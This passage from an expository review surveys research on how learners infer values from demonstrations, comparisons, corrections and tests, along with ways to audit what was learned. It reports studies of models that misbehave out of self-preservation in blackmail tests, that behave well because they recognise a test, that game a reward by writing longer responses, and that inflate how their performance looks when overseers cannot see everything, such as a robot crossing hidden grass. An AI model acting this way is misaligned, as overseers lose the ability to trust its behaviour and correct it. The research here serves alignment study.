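Baines and colleagues call this brittle, but it is also what a sensible learner should do. Profit now explained all 8,192 of the charter version's examples, while the charter explained only 8,028. Ambiguous examples don't favour either motive, however many there are, just as the walker's ten trips from habit added little evidence. The 164 informative examples can therefore decide between the motives. This is still a practical worry, because real training data contain mistakes and a developer may not know which 2% are wrong.

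A developer wouldn't have found the change by asking, because the two charter versions, with and without the contradictory examples, endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes this problem as common in language models, which often give explanations that don't match how they decide and fail to follow principles they state. It proposes training a model to change either its explanations or its behaviour until the two agree.

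The documents were also a poor substitute for examples of a rule. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Some of this gain came from examples within the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions.

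In a further experiment, the documents described an invented programming language, and the fine-tuning examples used only half of its unusual rules. The largest model's use of the rules in the examples rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the rules that were only in the documents fell from 75% to 50%. It may have learned from the examples that the missing rules didn't matter, much as a person watching demonstrations may infer a rule that is too simple.

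OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similarly disappointing result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to reason about maths and code. The copies still differed on questions that resembled the documents, but they behaved much alike on realistic tasks, where the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour sometimes did better. This isn't a direct test of Li and colleagues' method, because the documents told stories about AIs instead of explaining a spec, and the researchers didn't then train the copies on examples of good behaviour.

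### What else could explain the improvements

The two Anthropic studies don't quite show that models behave better when they learn the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain why responses with more ethical reasoning worked better. But the instruction that produced the reasoning also required the model to be open, to object to unjust rules and to leave final decisions to people. The new responses may therefore have demonstrated better actions as well as better reasons. Rewriting the advice could also have changed both.

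In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the midtrained models read an extra 41 million tokens about self-preservation, the motive behind the misbehaviour in the tests. Their comparison of explanations with subrules is fairer because it used equal amounts of each, and both kinds of text helped.

Explanations may not be the only way to get broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training.

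A second difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Pretraining for the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they can't have learned about it there, but they could still have recognised a scenario as contrived. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, which quotes Anthropic's documentation on this, reports that Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, although only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on prompts resembling these tests. OpenAI's researchers also warn that documents about AI misbehaviour might make models better at spotting tests without improving their behaviour.

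Anthropic also has a stake in the results. Its researchers wrote the constitution, trained the models and chose the tests, Claude produced much of the training data, and the company sells Claude. Li and colleagues released their trained Qwen models, so outsiders can check some of the results. Baines and colleagues reran the tests on versions trained with documents and written-out reasoning, and measured 3% and 11% misbehaviour, compared with the 5% and 7% Li and colleagues had reported. Outsiders can't do the same with Claude because its weights aren't public.

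### Getting more out of the demonstrations

Instead of adding explanations, a developer can try to infer a reward function from the examples. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do this with a method called PARED. It describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the length, and how much of the response concerns each of several topics. A simple classifier $D$ then estimates the probability that a response $\tau$ with features $\phi(\tau)$ came from the expert and not from the model. The reward is

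$$r(\tau) = \log D(\phi(\tau))$$

so the model earns more for responses that look like the expert's. As the model changes, the classifier trains again on its latest responses.

The researchers tried this on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with separate demonstrations for adults and children. Another AI compared each trained model's responses with those of the original. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won, leaving out ties:

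| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 58% |
| PARED | 72% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 86% | 66% |

PARED therefore learned something from the demonstrations that fine-tuning had missed. Rewarding the fine-tuned model directly for its helpfulness and harmlessness scores brought it down to 74%, so learning how the expert balanced the features helped here. With a second model, Gemma 3-4B, the direct reward did better than PARED (76% to 62%).

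A reward with named features is also easier to inspect. When the researchers stopped updating the classifier, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the classifier rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own. The weights showed that this happened because longer responses received a higher reward. When the researchers kept updating the classifier, the average stayed near 650 tokens.

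Those weights describe how the demonstrations differ from what the model currently writes, not what the expert values. If the model matched the expert on all eight features, the classifier could only guess, and every response would earn the same reward even though the expert still had preferences. The method also can't detect that the expert cares about something no feature measures, such as admitting uncertainty.

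Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations in these experiments came from other AI models. The AI judge may also have favoured a certain style or length, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking people for their reasons

People who compare two responses for a training set can also say why they prefer one. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer one says which words it didn't understand and asks for more context. Someone preferred the longer response because they found the shorter one snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, a learner might infer instead that the person likes detail.

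Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such reasons into general principles. They group similar reasons, summarise each group, and keep the principles that best predict people's choices. They then add principles from a survey that asked people how AI should behave, because comparisons of ordinary responses rarely involve serious risks. Their final list has five principles of each kind.

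They compared the new list with ten principles that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the new one. Another 50 people rated principles one at a time and agreed about equally with those from each list.

This doesn't show that the reasons helped. The older list was almost entirely about clear and detailed writing, while the new one also covered bias and false or harmful information. Every participant comment that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and the principles on those topics could have come from the survey. A fairer test would leave out the survey and compare principles drawn from choices alone with principles drawn from choices and reasons. Bell and colleagues accept that several sets of principles may still explain the same choices equally well.

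### Predicting what else will change

Training a model on one clearly stated value may also change its other behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues wanted to predict such side effects before training.

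They trained four models on each of 49 values separately and measured how the training affected 66 values, all taken from Anthropic's constitution. If a model acted on a value in a share $a$ of relevant dilemmas before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect was

$$G = \begin{cases} (a' - a)/(1 - a) & \text{if } a' \geq a \\ (a' - a)/a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, since it closes half of the remaining gap.

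They then tried to predict these effects from how similar two values are. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it acted on each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. No measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

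A correlation of 0.45 is too low to rely on for any particular pair of values, but it could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first. Comparing internal activity was also somewhat useful for whole sets of values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into its conversations. Models trained on sets of values that were similar by this measure were more likely to return to those values afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity in the wording of the values didn't predict this reliably.

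## Finding what the learner got wrong: comparisons, corrections and tests

Once a learner has seen a few demonstrations, it can try the task itself, and the teacher can look for what it misunderstood. The teacher can choose between two of the learner's trajectories, push it off a bad path, or set it a test.

### Questions worth answering

A choice between two trajectories gives the learner at most 1 bit of information, and often much less, so the learner should choose the pair carefully. Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that needs to know how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. To halve the range, it would ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

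Their rule picks the question $Q$ with the largest expected gain in information:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\big]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the learner is of the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the reward functions $R$ that the learner still considers possible. The best questions have answers that are hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to give.

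Suppose the delivery robot has learned from demonstrations that a patch of mud loses its owner an extra 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, with each value equally likely. An extra step loses the owner 1 point, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Would you rather cross... | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 patches, or walk 5 extra steps? | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 20 patches, or walk 50 extra steps? | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
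| 1 patch, or walk 50 extra steps? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 patch, or the same patch again? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The top two questions split the candidates in the same place, but the second has ten times as much at stake, so a noisily rational owner almost never answers it wrongly. A real owner might find 20 patches and 50 steps no easier to weigh up. An older rule, *volume removal*, scores questions only by the robot's uncertainty, so it gives a top score to the pointless last question. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm, and both groups found the questions chosen for information significantly easier.

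The robot can also work out when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty for the owner's time from each question's information gain, and stops when the penalty exceeds the gain from even the best question. If the penalty for each answer is equivalent to half a bit, the robot should ask about 20 patches but not about 2.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the learner should collect demonstrations before asking questions. A demonstration conveys the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing it. The argument is strongest for a single question, because a learner that picks questions one at a time isn't guaranteed to find the best series.

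Their 2020 results show the idea working on small problems. In three simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the learner as much as 20, 30 or 35 questions alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. With a simulated robot arm that was hard to control, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, because poor demonstrations made the learner confident in wrong conclusions.

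They then had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it once by giving five demonstrations and once by giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions. People significantly preferred the robot that had asked questions. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal when the block stood closer to it than in training, because it had put too much weight on avoiding the block. But people didn't find answering questions significantly easier than giving demonstrations, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

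### Corrections as comparisons

A teacher who sees only one mistake can correct just that part. For example, someone might push a robot arm away from a laptop while the arm is carrying coffee. Mehta and Losey treat such a push as a noisily rational choice. They assume that the corrected stretch of the path is better than the original and, as with demonstrations, better than slight variations on the correction. The second assumption is riskier, because someone who grabs the arm in a hurry may push it much too far, and the learner will treat the overshoot as deliberate.

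Mehta and Losey trained three neural networks on the same feedback and had the robot ask about pairs of trajectories that the networks ranked differently. In their 2022 simulations, a robot that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons did better than robots that also received six pieces of feedback, but of only one or two kinds. Corrections did well even on their own, probably because the robot updated after each one, so the next could address whatever was still wrong.

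They also compared their robot with earlier ones that learned only the weights for a fixed list of features. The earlier robots did as well or better when the list was complete, but usually did worse when the list left out something the person cared about, such as keeping a cup upright. One of them had distance to the goal as its only feature, so it treated every push as evidence about how much that distance mattered to the person.

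Newer work combines comparisons and demonstrations to learn about several values at once. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each named value its own reward function and each person a set of weights on those values. The learner has to infer both. They tested this on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the driving test, the values were correlated, which made the drivers' weights harder to infer.

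### Judging the decision or the result

All these methods need a model of how people compare trajectories. The usual model, which may be wrong, assumes that people prefer whichever fragment collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has more reward because the car hasn't been scraped, but most people would prefer the second.

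Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They score a fragment by its regret, the expected return that its actions $a_t$ give up compared with the best ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a good result and high regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

Fifty people who had learned the rewards in a delivery game made 1,812 comparisons in total. The usual model assigned their choices a typical probability of 54%, and the regret model assigned them 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The regret model therefore fit people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. The regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few comparisons to learn from, though both models led to it when there were many.

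Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* why a learner that mistakes judgments of decisions for judgments of reward can still behave well. It learns the *optimal advantage*, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. Treating this as the reward function leaves the best actions unchanged.

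But it hides whether the traveller likes station B for itself, because either way the advantage is zero for both train rides and $-5$ for staying at home. Comparisons of fragments could have settled the question if the traveller had judged them only by their rewards. Without an answer, the learner may send the traveller to B even after the line beyond it has closed, as with the split reward.

Small errors can also do damage. If the learner estimates that a round trip between two places is worth 0.1 points, when it should be worth zero or less, it can score more by repeating the trip than by finishing the task.

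A related problem arises when people do judge by reward but always compare fragments of the same length. Adding the same number to the reward for every step then changes no comparison. Suppose each step towards a goal loses the learner 1 point. A reward function that is 2 points higher at every step fits the comparisons equally well, but each step now earns a point, so the learner does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments.

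### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people behave more like the model instead of looking for a better model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgments.) The researchers taught every participant the rewards in a delivery game so that they could check the participants' answers against those rewards.

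Showing people each fragment's total reward, or its regret, moved their choices towards the matching model. This isn't possible in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function the learner is trying to find. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked. In a different game, people trained to add up rewards kept doing so, but training in regret no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers suspect that the people trained in regret were tired, since regret is harder to work out. Rewording the question helped only in some cases.

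People trained to add up rewards gave answers that fit that model more closely, yet the reward functions learned from those answers did comparatively badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. People can therefore use comparisons to teach, and the learner may not know when they are doing so.

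### Judging what nobody saw

Suppose a hedge hides part of the lawn from the robot's owner. The robot cuts across the hidden grass and arrives early. The owner assumes it kept to the path and prefers this trip to a slower one. A learner that models the owner as having seen the whole trip will infer that crossing the grass behind the hedge is fine.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied people who are noisily rational about what they believe happened. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on such people's feedback is guaranteed to produce *deceptive inflation*, where the learner makes its performance look better than it is, or *overjustification*, where it goes out of its way to make a good impression, or both. The robot behind the hedge is an example of deceptive inflation. A robot is overjustifying if it takes a long detour in full view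 just so its owner can see it avoiding the grass.

Lang and colleagues found that when the learner is told what the owner could see, feedback sometimes determines the value of every trajectory up to an added constant, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains. Suppose the owner always thinks there is an even chance that the robot crossed the hidden grass. Their choices then depend only on the average of the values of crossing it and keeping to the path. As with the sunny and rainy picnics, the learner can find the average but not which of the two is worse. The owner could resolve this by watching a recording or standing on the other side of the hedge.

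### Measuring how far off a reward function is

When the true reward function is known, as in a simulation, a researcher can compare it with the learner's. But subtracting one from the other would be misleading. For example, the goal-only and split rewards for the train journey differ by several points per step but lead to the same behaviour.

EPIC, a measure from 2020, therefore ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of measures that also ignore redistribution between chance outcomes. One of them works in three steps:

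1. Fix any policy $\pi$, such as choosing at random, and replace each reward by how much better that action is than following $\pi$: $C(R)(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.
2. Divide the results by their overall size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
3. Take half the distance between the two sets of numbers:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{C(R_1)}{\|C(R_1)\|} - \frac{C(R_2)}{\|C(R_2)\|} \right\|$$

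Suppose the traveller has the goal-only reward and can also take a taxi from B, which is worth 6 points to the train's 10. With a random $\pi$, the distances are:

| What the learner believes | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| The split reward, with its taxi worth 1 | 0 |
| The true rewards, all doubled | 0 |
| The taxi is worth 8 | 0.22 |
| The taxi is worth 10 and the train 6 | 0.78 |
| Every reward has the opposite sign | 1 |

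A learner that thinks the taxi is worth 8 still picks the train, but it ranks some of the worse plans wrongly. The traveller would rather toss a coin between staying at home and taking the train, worth 6.5 on average, than take the taxi trip, worth 5.4. The learner thinks the taxi trip is worth 7.2, so it ranks the taxi trip above the coin toss.

Seemingly minor choices in designing a measure affect how well it tracks lost return. In *STARC*'s tests, versions of EPIC that measured size and distance differently had correlations with lost return as far apart as 0.22 and 0.05.

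A distance of zero in one environment may also become nonzero if that environment changes, for example if the train line closes. Nobody can calculate the distance for a real person whose reward function is unknown, so these measures are useful mainly for testing learning methods on simulated teachers.

### Short tests

An auditor who can't compare reward functions can test what the learner does. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) calls a robot's policy $\pi'$ *$\epsilon$-value aligned* in an environment if it never falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best possible value:

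$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The delivery robot that estimates the penalty for mud at 3.5 points instead of 2.6 loses 0.4 points whenever it takes a 3-step detour. This loss is acceptable if $\epsilon$ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.1.

The paper looks for the smallest test that keeps the chances of passing a misaligned robot and of failing an aligned one below chosen limits. The questions can be about rewards, values, preferences or actions. If the tester can assume the robot plans rationally, the test can be very short. The two detours that were enough to teach the robot about mud are also enough to test it. It should take the 2-step detour and refuse the 4-step one.

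A robot that has only copied those two choices would also pass, and might then walk 7 extra steps to avoid a puddle. A tester who doesn't assume that the robot plans rationally has to test it in randomly sampled situations. A robot that goes wrong in 5% of situations has a 95% chance of passing each random trial, so it takes 59 trials to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. If it goes wrong in one situation in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 trials. The tester also has to draw the trials from the situations the robot will meet at work.

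### Tests in changed surroundings

Random trials in familiar settings are a poor way to identify a learner's goal, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines behaviour in unfamiliar settings. The researchers trained 298 small neural networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red diamond, and then trained most of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it went to. They tested all 276 possible pairs of objects, 100 times each.

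The choices of agents trained without distracting objects were surprisingly orderly. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour, and after training on a second goal, the agents still favoured features of the first to some extent.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the value of its colour plus that of its shape. Training raises both until the goal's total value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond 2 points each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has 2 points for being red, so training adds only 1 point to red and 1 to cross. The agent now values diamonds at 2 and crosses at 1, and will usually choose a blue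 diamond over a black cross, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching red crosses. If the second goal had been a black cross, crosses would have gained 2 points.

The full version of this model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. The researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and only one kind of network in one kind of maze, so the particular preferences may not carry over to other systems. An auditor can learn little about what remains from earlier tasks from an agent's good performance on the latest one.

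Language models can also pursue things that only look like goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids described in text. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. An auditor who saw only grids with doors would have had no reason to suspect that the model would go after a useless key.

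Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why such tests aren't enough. A model may fail because it can't do the task, rather than because it has a different goal. A model with the wrong goal may also behave well because doing so is useful to it. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity, from which they could recover a rough map of the grid, including the goal's location, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with both. But the map shows how the model represents the grid, which doesn't by itself reveal what the model is trying to achieve.

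### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

Even unlimited testing can't establish what a learner will do in every environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on a *world model*, its internal picture of how its surroundings work. They derive bounds on what such an agent might do in a new environment, given only its past behaviour. These bounds limit any method that uses behaviour alone.

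A rough calculation shows how a limit can arise. Suppose tests show that a robot values the pavement 2 points above the lawn. In a new park, it must choose one route for all its trips, and a share $p$ of them will involve something no test covered. On those trips, the difference could be anything from $-10$ to 10 points. The average difference is then at least

$$2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$$

This is positive only if $p$ is below one-sixth. Above that, we can't tell from the tests which route the robot will take. It also matters how often the *robot* expects the unfamiliar trips to occur, and its estimate may be wrong.

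### A checking procedure

Suppose the robot in the park has kept off the grass throughout its training, and its owner wants to know whether it has understood. They could proceed as follows:

1. List the explanations that fit what the robot has done. It may be avoiding grass, avoiding anything green, copying its owner's route, or avoiding grass only where its owner can see it.
2. For each pair of explanations, find a trial in which they predict different actions. Dry brown grass separates "grass" from "green", and closing the usual path exposes a copyist. A hidden camera helps with the last explanation, as long as the robot can't tell that it is there.
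3. Run a control for each trial, to check that the robot can do what the trial requires. A robot that can't recognise brown grass needs different help from one that doesn't mind walking on it.
4. Correct any mistakes with whichever method suits them: a push for one bad stretch of a path, or a comparison for a trade-off. The person making comparisons should see the whole trajectory and know whether to judge the decisions or the result.
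5. Test again with new trials. The robot may have learned the old ones individually.
6. Repeat the tests after any further training and before using the robot somewhere new.

If the robot passes, the owner can rule out the explanations that predicted different actions, unless it passed by luck. After 59 random trials without a mistake, they can be fairly confident that it goes wrong in fewer than 5% of situations like those. They can't rule out an explanation they never thought of, or one that predicts the actions they saw in every trial. A robot that avoids grass because grass slows its wheels would pass all these tests, and might start crossing the lawn when its owner fits bigger wheels.
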